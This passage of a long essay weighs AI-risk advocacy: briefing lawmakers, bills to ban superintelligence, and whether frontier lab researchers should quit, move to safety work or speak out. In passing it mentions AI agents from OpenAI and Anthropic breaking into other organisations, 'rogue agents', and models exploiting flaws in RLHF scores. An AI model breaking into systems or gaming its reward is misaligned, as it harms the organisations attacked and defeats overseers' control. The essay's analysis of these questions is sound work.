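He blames his own side for part of this. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation and named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign. It had earlier removed the page about risks from its own website to look more respectable, which he now regrets. He also searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation and found that fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or anything close to it, though about 7% mentioned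 loss of control. He attributes the low figure to self-censorship, but many of the submitters may not believe that AI could cause extinction. The joint submission is better evidence of self-censorship because he knew what the organisations that wrote it thought in private.

### Soares on courage

Nate Soares thinks advocates do damage when they hide what worries them. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could start within three years.

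Soares's explanation is that listeners pick up on how a speaker feels about a belief. A speaker who seems ashamed of it invites others to treat it as shameful, while one who presents it as a serious concern shared by Nobel laureates is taken more seriously. His advice is about content, and he accepts that an arrogant tone puts people off. One reply to the essay warned against treating a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience.

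Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have made AI companies file annual safety reports. He advised its drafters, some of whom were his friends, to say outright that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules with real force. Legislators weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports, and politicians notice the mismatch. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance talking about AI regulation as if AI were any other industry, but they were discussing regulation in general, and neither had a vote on a California bill. Soares admits that the episode fits his friend's view as well as his own.

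The response to his book is somewhat better evidence. Before publication, he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately were not yet willing to do so in public. The friend from SB 1047 was surprised by how good the endorsements were, but pointed out that courage might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023. Endorsing a book also commits a person to much less than a vote does.

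### What direct contact produced

ControlAI, a campaign group, has tried the blunt approach with a larger number of lawmakers. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser García Martínez, describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At first she looked for members interested in AI, but that was slow, so she began writing to others too, and kept writing until they answered.

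A briefing lasted 45 minutes. García Martínez thought a stranger from a campaign group had too little authority to say that AI might cause extinction, so she showed people the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and the names of the lab chiefs who had signed it. Then she explained that developers grow AI systems from data and don't fully understand the result. She brought polls and press cuttings, and compared AI with drugs and aircraft, which companies must prove safe before selling them. At the end she asked them to publicly support a statement acknowledging the extinction risk and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems.

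Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots. One staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Several people said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that they were glad to hear about the risks. One in three of the lawmakers, at least 23 people, agreed to support the statement, although ControlAI had heard at the outset that no lawmaker would accept such strong wording. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a later total of over a hundred parliamentarians, but still argues that extinction is the wrong opening for a mass campaign.

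ControlAI is reporting on its own work, and lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to it than those who don't. García Martínez knows that British politicians are too polite to call a briefing stupid, so she counts signatures and introductions rather than compliments, though signing a statement still takes little commitment. Nobody offered a similar group of lawmakers a milder statement, so the blunt wording may have won support or may only have lost less of it than people expected. The result does show that the people who predicted no signatures were wrong.

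The head of CeSIA expects little from a single meeting. He cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by a tiny amount, about 0.08 standard deviations, and he thinks officials need to hear the same warning repeatedly from people who don't work together. He says that ControlAI's only staff member in Canada got a cross-party group of MPs to sign a statement, and that parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Hearings are a better sign of interest than signatures because they take up a parliament's time.

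The American evidence from autumn 2026 is more dramatic and mostly second-hand. Soares himself told the magazine *Intelligencer* about lawmakers crowding into his meeting, in an account quoted by thezvi. It seemed to him to be the first time they had asked such questions. Casar's position is easier to check because he has acted in public. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he compared superintelligence to a superweapon that could defy commands to switch it off. He and Sanders then unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules.

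This bill is much closer to what MIRI wants than the data-centre bill Sanders proposed in March. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the bill defines superintelligence to include any AI able to "destroy or disempower humanity", and that it also targets AI systems that build their own successors. So far this goes against Leicht's prediction of capture, though the bargaining he feared would come later. When an interviewer asked Casar whether colleagues supported the bill, he spoke of "incredible support" but named no supporters.

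Some people would rather wait for a disaster to change minds. The head of CeSIA rejected this because officials might not recognise one. When Anthropic's model Mythos showed what AI could do in cybersecurity, the ministerial advisers he met dealt only with the cybersecurity problem, and some asked whether it was all hype. He drew on Elmore's argument that an event changes minds only if people already believe that such an event would mean danger, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. He also doubted that a sufficiently convincing warning would come in time. American lawmakers' reaction to the Hugging Face break-in suggests he was too pessimistic about that, at least in Washington, though Casar's case fits his point about preparation.

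### Is bipartisan advocacy harmless?

Green-Lowe claims that advocacy aimed at both parties is harmless, and that fear of a backfire therefore can't justify avoiding advocacy altogether. He concedes that rude or clueless advocates do harm. He thinks the rest need ordinary good manners and about four hours of training in habits such as not comparing AI with global warming in front of Republicans. He also thinks they should insist that any bill they endorse has sponsors from both parties. The Biden order had no Republican backing, and a commenter on his essays argued that it was enough by itself to create lasting Republican opposition. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was shallower, since Republican staffers he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for the Trump administration to take a position.

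In September 2026 Trump called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX", as MeriTalk reported, and the Republican congressman Brett Guthrie argued something similar. But the warnings also had support on the right. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon among the scheduled speakers at a Future of Life Institute event, alongside Sanders and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. One observer of an October Senate hearing on rogue AI found it extremely bipartisan.

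But Casar's bill came from a Democrat and an independent who sits with the Democrats, and both said it should be a priority for Democrats if they won Congress in November. Under Green-Lowe's rule, advocates should withhold their endorsement until a Republican signs on, but they can't stop a congressman from introducing the bill without one. A public warning, such as a book, can persuade any politician who comes across it, and politicians have elections to win. So Green-Lowe's claim is nearly true by definition for advocacy that stays bipartisan, but we can infer little from it about a campaign that only starts out bipartisan. Elmore was less confident. She called politicisation the biggest danger of going public, and in 2023 she imagined Trump adopting the slogan "Pause AI" and turning everyone else against it. She thought AI would become a party issue whatever advocates did, and recommended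 a broad coalition.

Bipartisan sponsorship also doesn't guarantee that a bill is good, and it makes a bad law harder to repeal. Green-Lowe has good reason to say that bipartisan advocacy is safer than working with one party, but calling it "harmless" is an overstatement.

### Had everyone already been reached?

In 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, argued that nearly all the machine learning researchers and academics who cared about AI risk had made up their minds, and that more frightening papers and demonstrations wouldn't move them. He had largely given up on policymakers too. He thought the general public was the best audience left, so he agreed with Elmore about whom to address next.

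Ruthenis was too pessimistic about policymakers. Most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met in those same months knew too little about AI to have rejected the argument, and Casar was still open to it. The evidence on researchers is less clear. One critic told Ruthenis that researchers revise their views all the time, particularly as the systems they study come to resemble the dangerous ones. Some have since acted on their fears. According to thezvi, Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team's chips would speed up AI that was already moving too fast, though he may have believed that for years. A real break-in at another company is also a different kind of evidence from a laboratory demonstration, so Ruthenis could still be right about demonstrations.

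Ruthenis worried that protests would introduce people to extinction risk from AI as a fringe cause, and that labs would encourage the association. Elmore called this fear baseless and said that big protests have to grow out of small ones. Another participant had joined large German protests that, as he remembered it, grew without months of small ones beforehand. Others replied that those had drawn on decades of environmental organising. PauseAI's protests in San Francisco had stayed at 25 to 40 people. An activist who handed out leaflets estimated that a quarter to a half of passers-by were open to the extinction argument, while most of the others paid more attention to jobs, deepfakes or military uses. Elmore said she was confident in her view, but admitted that there was no good data on which protests work.

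A defender of the small protests compared them to the German environmental movement before the Fukushima nuclear accident. He argued that this movement turned the accident into mass protest, while countries without one did almost nothing in response. If he is right, PauseAI's turnout after July 2026 is a better test of its usefulness than its turnout in quieter years.

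## The case for leaving a frontier lab and urging others to leave

Outsiders worried about AI ask current and prospective frontier lab staff for four different things: to turn down the job, to quit, to move from capabilities work to safety work, or to stay and say publicly what they think of the race. Critics of the labs often treat these as one request, although an objection to one may not apply to another. For example, employees may worry that someone less careful would replace them if they quit, but that is no reason to keep quiet if they stay. The requests also conflict, since a critic who thinks lab safety work does harm won't want anyone to move into it.

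### Do not join

Joe Rogero wrote in June 2025 that when promising software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier lab, he always says no. In his view, a lab's main product is research that makes models more capable, and no lab is on track to align systems smarter than people. He thinks the same objection applies to jobs on safety teams, because most lab safety work either improves the next product or makes further scaling look acceptable. For instance, tests for dangerous abilities also give engineers a score they can try to raise.

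Rogero then responds to the reasons people give for joining anyway. To steer a lab from inside, a newcomer would have to gain influence, avoid absorbing the company's outlook, push against its financial incentives and survive the backlash long enough to matter. He thinks people have already tried this at OpenAI and lost. Others hope to sound the alarm at a critical moment, but labs will probably show their most sensitive work only to senior staff. A whistleblower also usually gets only one chance, and so is tempted to wait for proof that no outsider could dispute. To people who want to join to build their skills, he replies that anyone good enough to get hired can already do useful research elsewhere. He suggests independent groups such as METR, and above all policy work.

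This argument is persuasive about newcomers but less so about someone with ten years' seniority, whom Rogero also advises to leave. He credits labs with landmark safety research but replies that one more researcher wouldn't improve the odds much. The same could be said of one more researcher at METR. So his case depends on showing that a new recruit does a lot of harm by joining.

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that much of the harm comes from safety staff improving their employer's reputation. A lab that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Ellen also argues that engineers will make AI systems more complex and more connected faster than anyone can learn to contain them, and that managers under competitive pressure can reassign safety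 staff to product work. His only example of reassignment was hearsay about Google DeepMind, which he said he could not confirm.

Ellen's best evidence on recruitment concerns 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. Its job board described lab vacancies, including some in product engineering and IT support, as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. Ellen complained privately in 2023, and nine months later the board had removed one of the jobs he had flagged. Benjamin, who wrote the organisation's main article on the subject, answered that working at a lab can be the best step for some readers, even in a role outside safety. Neither had figures on how many people labs hired through the board, or how many would have applied without it.

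Ellen wants the whole community to withdraw its endorsement, rather than leave the decision to individuals. He says he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs. He is betting that politicians will restrain companies that look careless sooner than companies that look responsible. If politicians don't act, the world will still have the careless companies.

### Quit

*Do you work at an AI lab?* is an open appeal whose full title adds "Please quit". It tells staff that they are smart enough to see through their employers' promises, and that if they stay, sorrow will engulf them in their last moments. The author provides a short resignation letter, "effective immediately", and offers to help anyone who has trouble finding another job.

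The appeal rests on an old argument that people shouldn't help build something they think may kill everyone, even if someone else would take their place. A commenter who put the chance of that outcome above 50% objected that the replacement would be almost as good at the work and care far less about the danger. The author answered that advancing AI now is immoral and undemocratic. This doesn't rebut the objection, but it doesn't have to for someone who thinks certain kinds of work are wrong in themselves. The author's prediction that the catastrophe "will not happen" if readers quit is weaker, because no single resignation could prevent it.

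Its tone is also a problem. Another commenter compared it to telling an atheist that he already knows Jesus is God and is only resisting. Some lab staff simply disagree. In a later discussion, one OpenAI employee called dangerous superintelligence the most likely top threat to humanity, but put the odds of disaster in the next few decades at "tiny" and felt good about speeding up capabilities. An appeal to this person's hidden conscience would not work, because the disagreement is about timing.

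A more careful argument for leaving is that working at a lab may distort a researcher's judgement. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, Holly Elmore holds that no one should work for the labs. A commenter with no firm view on that drew two hypotheses from it: people underestimate how far money, power and prestige will change their beliefs, and they overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them. Across any group, the influence people exert must equal the influence they receive, so they can't all be net influencers. A given safety researcher may not have been swayed, but their own confidence is poor evidence of that, so anyone who joins should write down beforehand what would make them leave and ask an outsider to hold them to it.

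A gentler way to encourage departures, proposed on LessWrong, is to find capabilities researchers who already want to leave, ask what is stopping them, and offer them a scholarship and personal support. This puts no pressure on people who are content, and it deals with obstacles that the resignation letter leaves out. The letter is right that no contract can force someone to keep working, but an employee whose visa or unvested shares depend on the job could lose them by quitting.

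### Move to safety work, if the line holds

Asking people to change teams makes sense only if they can tell safety work from capabilities work. The standard hard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model without anyone having to write down what a good answer is. People compare two of the model's answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

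This appealed to safety researchers because nobody can write down human values either. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who led much of the early work, hoped to learn how to give AI systems goals too complicated to specify by hand. Researchers could also study the method's failures while models were still too weak for those failures to be dangerous. For example, a model might learn to get high scores without doing the task.

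The same training, RLHF, turned a program that continues text into an assistant that people would pay for. Critics say it was entirely predictable that OpenAI's leaders would use this success to attract investment and spend the money on researchers and computing power. Christiano, quoted in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* by the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI for longer and progress was slower at first and then faster. Conjecture replied that progress grows exponentially, so a small early gain has large effects later, and that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own.

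The exponential part of this reply is overstated. Suppose that the capability of AI, on some scale, doubles every 12 months, and that a safety technique makes models 10% better once. The gap in capability then widens every year, but the date on which AI reaches any given level comes only 12 × log₂(1.1), or about 1.65, months sooner, whether the technique arrived in 2017 or 2025. Ten such techniques would bring that date forward by more than 16 months, so Conjecture's point that the effects add up is stronger. The loss of time could also be large if a popular product drew in enough money to speed up the doubling itself, as critics believe ChatGPT did.

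They can't show how much of that was due to RLHF. The method was so commercially useful that another lab might have found it soon afterwards, in which case the safety researchers brought the race forward only by the length of that delay. In one argument about this, a defender said that alignment depends on the details of real systems, so researchers who refuse to contribute anything to capabilities will contribute nothing to alignment. His critic agreed, and concluded that society should slow down both. The defender doubted that the extra years would have helped, because he thought researchers had to see the real systems first. The critic wanted the time to build other defences, including legal ones.

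Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed a pledge for safety staff at labs. They would not work on capabilities, and they would take on each project, even one billed as safety, only after deciding that it would do more good than harm. They would resist the easier promotions and greater respect that other work might bring. Gao later added that they should stay in touch with people outside the labs whose views on safety they respect, and let those people criticise the plan.

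Gao has never formally taken the pledge, but says he has kept to roughly these rules throughout his five years at OpenAI. They rule out making RLHF work better, training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and working on the model spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. He says he had many chances to do such work and never did. The closest he came was research on how models exploit flaws in the scores that RLHF gives them, in which he studied the failure rather than improving the product.

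Gao thinks the average safety project at a lab is probably harmful, a view close to Rogero's, but they disagree about whether a careful person can pick out the exceptions. One critic of the pledge said that contributions to capabilities are easier to see than contributions to safety, so conscientious people will give up a lot of safety work to avoid a little acceleration. Another guessed that a unit of safety work does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but he didn't explain the estimate. If it is even roughly right, Gao's rules are too strict. A different worry is that people who have promised to do only good projects will convince themselves that every project is good. The pledge relies on outside critics to prevent this, which works only if the employee picks critics who are willing to say no.

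Some people suggested that staff could instead make up for their work by donating to safety groups. A commenter pointed out that this gives donors another reason to keep earning and to do whatever the company asks. He thought promising to give nearly everything above $100,000 to a random ineffective charity would protect their judgement better.

### Stay and say so

In a 2025 essay, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who posts on LessWrong as Ishual, ask worried lab staff to say publicly that the race is unacceptable and that they would support a ban on building superintelligence. They don't ask staff to leave. They also want people with influence inside a lab to get it to promise not to punish colleagues for speaking, and to say publicly if they fail. They think the wider safety community should praise those who join a lab and speak out, and be deeply sceptical of those who join and stay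 silent.

They argue that coordination requires each side to know that the others want it. A researcher who would welcome a halt but never says so leaves like-minded colleagues believing they are alone and officials believing that the experts are content. They compare this with the nuclear arms race, in which the United States did not disarm by itself but made clear that it would prefer an agreement. A lab employee could similarly say that if some lab must win, it should be theirs, but that they would rather the world stopped all the labs. Buteau thinks this is more loyal to the employer than demanding safety measures that would burden only that company.

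Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He didn't think a ban was politically realistic, and he expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce his influence. He would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly supported shutting everything down. Nate Soares replied that even a dozen respected people speaking out at one lab would change what their colleagues felt able to say. He said several elected officials had told him they were struck that lab staff never ask the world to stop them.

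Events in July 2026 provide some evidence on this, but it is limited. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that staff at the leading labs, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The number of signatories is more than 20 times Nanda's figure. But they asked for the means to slow down, a much milder request than a ban, and they signed within two weeks of learning about the Hugging Face break-in. The statement does show that many lab employees will take a public position without resigning if the wording suits them and others sign too.

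Some were still afraid to be identified. In the copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list that akrolsmir (2026) posted, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Experience seems to differ between labs. One Anthropic employee who does capabilities work wrote under the 2025 essay that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a big improvement, and that people could say such things inside the company without much penalty. Nanda guessed that a researcher who kept raising the subject in interviews would lose permission to give them. Soares said the researcher should leave a lab with that policy and publicly give the policy as the reason.

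The demand that outsiders distrust silent employees is the hardest part of the essay to defend. One reader called it a threat. Buteau compared it to the dirty looks people give someone who takes all the pizza at a conference. That is a fair description of how norms work, but a researcher's reasons for staying silent aren't visible the way an empty pizza box is. Nanda asked readers to remember that he might just disagree with them.

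### Stop together

The Anthropic employee added that if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way, quitting would probably be the right choice. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted to LessWrong in May 2026, describes a way to find out whether enough staff do. Each signatory promises to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab make the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety work. The suggested labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

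A survey would first establish what values of N and K people could accept. A website would then collect real names, check where each person works, and keep the names secret unless every lab reached N. Until then it would publish only the totals, with the labs labelled A, B, C and so on.

An invented example shows how the pledge protects the first person to sign. Suppose there are three labs and N is 200. Alice, at Lab A, signs first. The totals are 1, 0 and 0, so she keeps working as usual. Months later they are 240, 205 and 199, and still nobody has stopped. Then one more person signs at Lab C, and all 645 signatories stop work at once. Suppose Alice thinks she would have a 90% chance of being sacked if she walked out alone, but a 30% chance in a mass walkout, because a lab can't easily sack 200 researchers in a week. If she thinks the pledge has a 10% chance of ever taking effect, signing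 gives her a 3% risk of losing her job (0.1 × 0.3).

That protection depends on secrecy. If there is also a 5% chance that the names leak early, and a 50% chance that her employer dismisses her when they do, her risk rises by 2.5 percentage points, nearly doubling. Someone also has to check that signatories work where they claim, and the obvious way is to write to their work email address, which the employer controls. The proposal's author sees no risk-free method.

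The low risk also makes signing weaker evidence of commitment. The author hopes that the published totals would impress governments more than an open letter does, because they would count people willing to make a sacrifice. But people who think the pledge will never take effect can sign it without expecting to give up much. A lower N would make each signature mean more, but it would protect the signatories less. The author also expects some benefit if nobody signs, since that would show that the industry can't regulate itself, but a lab could just as easily say that its staff aren't worried.

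The July statement gives a rough idea of what N could be. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a tally from the evening of 28 July that found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, including DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn headcounts, these were 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of employees. If every signature had been a pledge and N had been 200, Google would have been one short. xAI was not on the list, so a rule that required every lab to reach N would have failed at any N. Signing a statement is also a much smaller commitment than stopping work for months.

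Even if every lab reached that point, signatories might hesitate when the time came to leave. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a model of two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. If they can monitor each other closely enough, both eventually stop, but each wants to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. The pledge removes the danger of signing first but not of walking out first, because nothing forces the other 644 to leave. Publishing the names would at least embarrass signatories who stayed.

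Immigrants would take a bigger risk. Holders of H-1B visas, which tie skilled workers to an employer, have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, though many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents. Staff at Chinese labs might face consequences worse than dismissal. Leaving those labs out would make the pledge easier to fulfil, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of letting Chinese labs take the lead.

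*What if AI safety employees unionised* considers a related idea, a joint contract in which staff agree to resign if their company crosses certain red lines. Because their own company's conduct would trigger the resignations, staff at one lab could act without waiting for staff at others. The author first considered an ordinary union but found American law discouraging, because employers don't have to bargain over business strategy, supervisors can't join, and companies may permanently replace people who strike over economic demands. A labour-law commentator later persuaded the author that a union was more feasible than these obstacles suggest.

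The contract's weak point is the wording of its red lines. Few people will give up millions of dollars in unvested shares because a model misbehaved in a test, so mild red lines wouldn't frighten an employer, and severe ones might not be crossed until it was too late. A company could also look for ways to avoid technically crossing them. The author suggests that nonprofits could sponsor the visas of people who resign, because the annual cap on H-1B visas doesn't apply to them. But the nonprofits would have to provide real jobs, perhaps for dozens of researchers in the same week.

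Both plans assume that labs still need their researchers. A commenter on the conditional pledge suggested that progress might depend more on computing power than on people, and estimated that the labs he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders. A year-long stoppage would do little, by that estimate, unless those labs joined in. The pledge's author thought that a walkout would still slow progress in 2026, but agreed that researchers might not have much longer to make a major impact.

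## The case for staying and for persuading lab researchers without pressure

Persuading worried researchers to leave the frontier labs could make the world less safe, because the people left running the labs would be less worried about the risks. A campaign could also do damage without persuading anyone to leave, if it puts researchers off AI safety altogether. Many people who raise these objections agree that the labs are taking serious risks, but disagree with the labs' critics about how resignations and accusations affect the people who stay.

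### Shaming the companies that can feel shame

In August 2022 Scott Alexander compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. Two of the biggest safety teams, he noted, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, the two biggest companies pushing AI forward. Some readers wanted safety people to behave more like environmental activists, or at least to glare at friends who took capabilities jobs. Alexander found the case for this "pretty slim".

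Alexander's main reason was that shame works only on companies able to feel it. In 2022 he thought those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which took safety arguments seriously. If they slowed down because their leaders had second thoughts or their employees quit, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less, such as Facebook. He asked whether readers would rather have superintelligence built by OpenAI in 2040, by Facebook in 2044 or by China in 2048. He made up the dates and admitted that a thirty-year gap might be long enough to transform alignment research.

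He also thought the safety field had a lot to lose. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them the latest models and were willing to discuss a common policy on publishing dangerous results. The field also needed recruits. Most of the likely ones were students, academics and open-source programmers who enjoyed AI research, and they might come to see safety people the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

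Alexander's list of careful companies looks less credible after July 2026, because the agents that broke into other organisations belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. But his argument depends only on these labs being more careful than whichever company would overtake them.

Grace replied to him in December 2022. She thought people assumed that AI was an arms race without checking the incentives, so she started with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10 units in a catastrophe instead. Now, if the other player holds back, a player expects to lose 1 unit by building and nothing by holding back. If the other player builds, a player expects to lose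 6 units by building and 10 by holding back. So each player does best by copying the other.

We can work out what Grace's payoffs imply for any chance of catastrophe, p. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which beats holding back only if p is below 45%. If the other player is building anyway, joining in is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so joining in is better until p reaches 90%. Grace stressed that her numbers were invented and that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of the research. A bigger loss greatly lowers the 45% threshold but doesn't change the 90% one, because a player loses the same amount in a catastrophe whether or not they helped to cause it. The simple game therefore supports caution between companies that would each stop if the other did. That support is much weaker for someone who thinks, as Alexander did, that the company behind will build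 regardless.

Grace had a more detailed model for that case. Each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and some of its safety work also helps the other side. In one version, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. That player should still choose safety if half of the safety work carries over to the rival, because getting the rival halfway to safe is worth more than a chance of winning. A researcher who leaves a careful lab to do public safety research is making a similar choice, which works only if the careless company uses the research.

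She also objected to calling such pressure a betrayal of friends in the labs. In her survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, so asking these people for caution is hardly working against them. She accepted that the people in charge of capabilities might retaliate, but said advocates should call this "we might get punished" rather than concede that they had been disloyal. And if safety researchers did need to stay friendly with the labs, plenty of other people could apply the pressure. That is a good answer to Alexander's worry about lost goodwill, but it doesn't address his worry about the lead, since a careful company that slows down under outside pressure still falls behind.

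### Who fills the vacancy

Replaceability is the degree to which a new hire makes up the output of the person who left. Lab staff sometimes use it as an excuse, on the grounds that the work would get done anyway. The better argument for staying applies it unevenly. A successor may replace nearly all of a departing researcher's output and hardly any of their concern about catastrophe, so the lab moves almost as fast and worries less. If this happens often enough, the result is evaporative cooling, in which a group grows less cautious because its most worried members leave first. By August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to a former researcher whom Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, cited. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

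Someone on LessWrong objected that a plan to talk researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere out of their jobs would remove the ones who care most about alignment, since no campaign will persuade everyone. The plan's author compared this argument to leaving Iran's nuclear scientists in place to restrain their more radical colleagues. He didn't want anyone who was really working on alignment to leave, but he doubted that researchers named on capabilities papers were restraining anyone.

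The argument depends on who replaces the researchers who leave, as an invented example shows. A lab has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them (20%) are worried about catastrophe. A campaign persuades 50 of the worried researchers to leave, and the lab hires 50 replacements, of whom five (10%) are worried. The lab now has 155 worried researchers, or 15.5%. If the researchers who left did an average amount of work and their replacements are 95% as productive, the lab loses the output of 2.5 people, or 0.25% of its total. If the replacements are only half as productive, it loses 2.5%.

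| What happens to the 50 jobs | Worried share afterwards | Fall in output | Extra time to do a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements are 95% as productive | 15.5% | 0.25% | about 1 day |
| Replacements are 50% as productive | 15.5% | 2.5% | about 9 days |
| The lab can't fill the jobs | 15.8% | 5% | about 19 days |

The replacements' opinions make little difference. Even if they were as worried as the lab's original staff, the share would still fall to 16%. Nearly all the loss comes from the 50 people leaving, so a campaign can't rely on the lab's hiring to prevent it.

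How much the campaign slows the lab depends on how scarce talent is. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) argues that replaceability is a weak excuse for taking a harmful job. The person who gets an offer is probably better at the work than the next candidate, and the labs' high salaries and quick hiring suggest that they are short of good people, so an extra researcher adds to the work done. By the same reasoning, a resignation reduces it, and the lower rows of the table may be closer to the truth than the top one. However, a lab can also fill its vacancies by hiring from a competitor, which shifts part of the slowdown to that competitor. The article adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important consideration, and this difficulty also limits how much weight the table can bear.

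It also matters what the leavers do next. If all 50 became full-time advocates for AI governance, they would nearly double the number that Green-Lowe counted in the United States in 2025. That could easily do more good than a few days' delay at one lab. A job advertisement for METR, posted on a forum after the Hugging Face break-in, claimed that the average research engineer who wants to do good should work at METR rather than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Recruiters have an interest in making such claims, but METR's investigation of the break-in does show that outsiders can do work the labs need. These benefits would be lost if the 50 retired or took the same job at a competing lab.

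The most important assumption is that worried staff have influence. If nobody listens to them, a fall in their share from 20% to 15.5% does no harm, and someone who wants AI to slow down should welcome even one day of delay, but if they can stop a reckless release, the same fall might be very harmful. Outreach can also change the opinions of people who keep their jobs. The LessWrong plan describes a researcher who becomes worried but stays out of inertia as a likely partial success. In the example, 45 such researchers would bring the share back to 20%.

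### An argument about the price

In August 2026, in the discussion of Gao's pledge for safety staff, one writer thought that the average replacement for a researcher who quit would be "a tiny bit less competent and a lot less risk-aware". He guessed that a shaming campaign that drove out some of the worried researchers and few of the others would slow AI by 1% and make the field 10% less aware of the danger, a loss he considered absurdly large for the delay gained. He imagined that if many people had taken the advice to quit years earlier, rogue agents would still have appeared, perhaps a year later, at labs that cared less about them, disclosed less and did nothing to support a pause or regulation.

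His figures don't fit his own premise very well. If his 10% means a tenth of the worried staff, about 22 people in his example would have to leave to reduce the worried group by that much, since two of their replacements would also be worried. If the replacements were 95% as productive, output would fall by only about 0.11%. For output to fall by his 1%, they would have to be about half as productive, which is much more than the tiny difference he assumed. So if the difference in competence is tiny, the trade was even worse than he claimed, and if output would fall by 1%, labs can't replace people as easily as he thought.

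His opponent said this was the wrong comparison, because someone who leaves can spend the same effort opposing the lab from outside. He said which works better depends on how "far gone" the company is. He thought Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, had done more good by leaving and opposing the company than he could have done by staying. Besides resignations, he wanted talented people to feel dirty about building AI. He said society had held back nuclear power through regulation and public opinion, and he thought the same could happen to AI if they did.

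The first writer didn't object to regulation or to warning the public. He concluded only that it was bad to discourage researchers who care about AI risk from working in the field. His opponent's best reply was the unusual case of Kokotajlo, who quit and became well known for his warnings. Most people who quit don't become well known, but few who stay ever change a major decision either, so neither writer should judge a whole policy by its most impressive example.

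### Ten worried people at a careless lab

The value of worried staff probably depends on how many there already are. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) describes a company in a hurry where ten employees take misalignment seriously but the leaders, who occasionally talk about AI risk, do not. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems even if they are misaligned, thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful.

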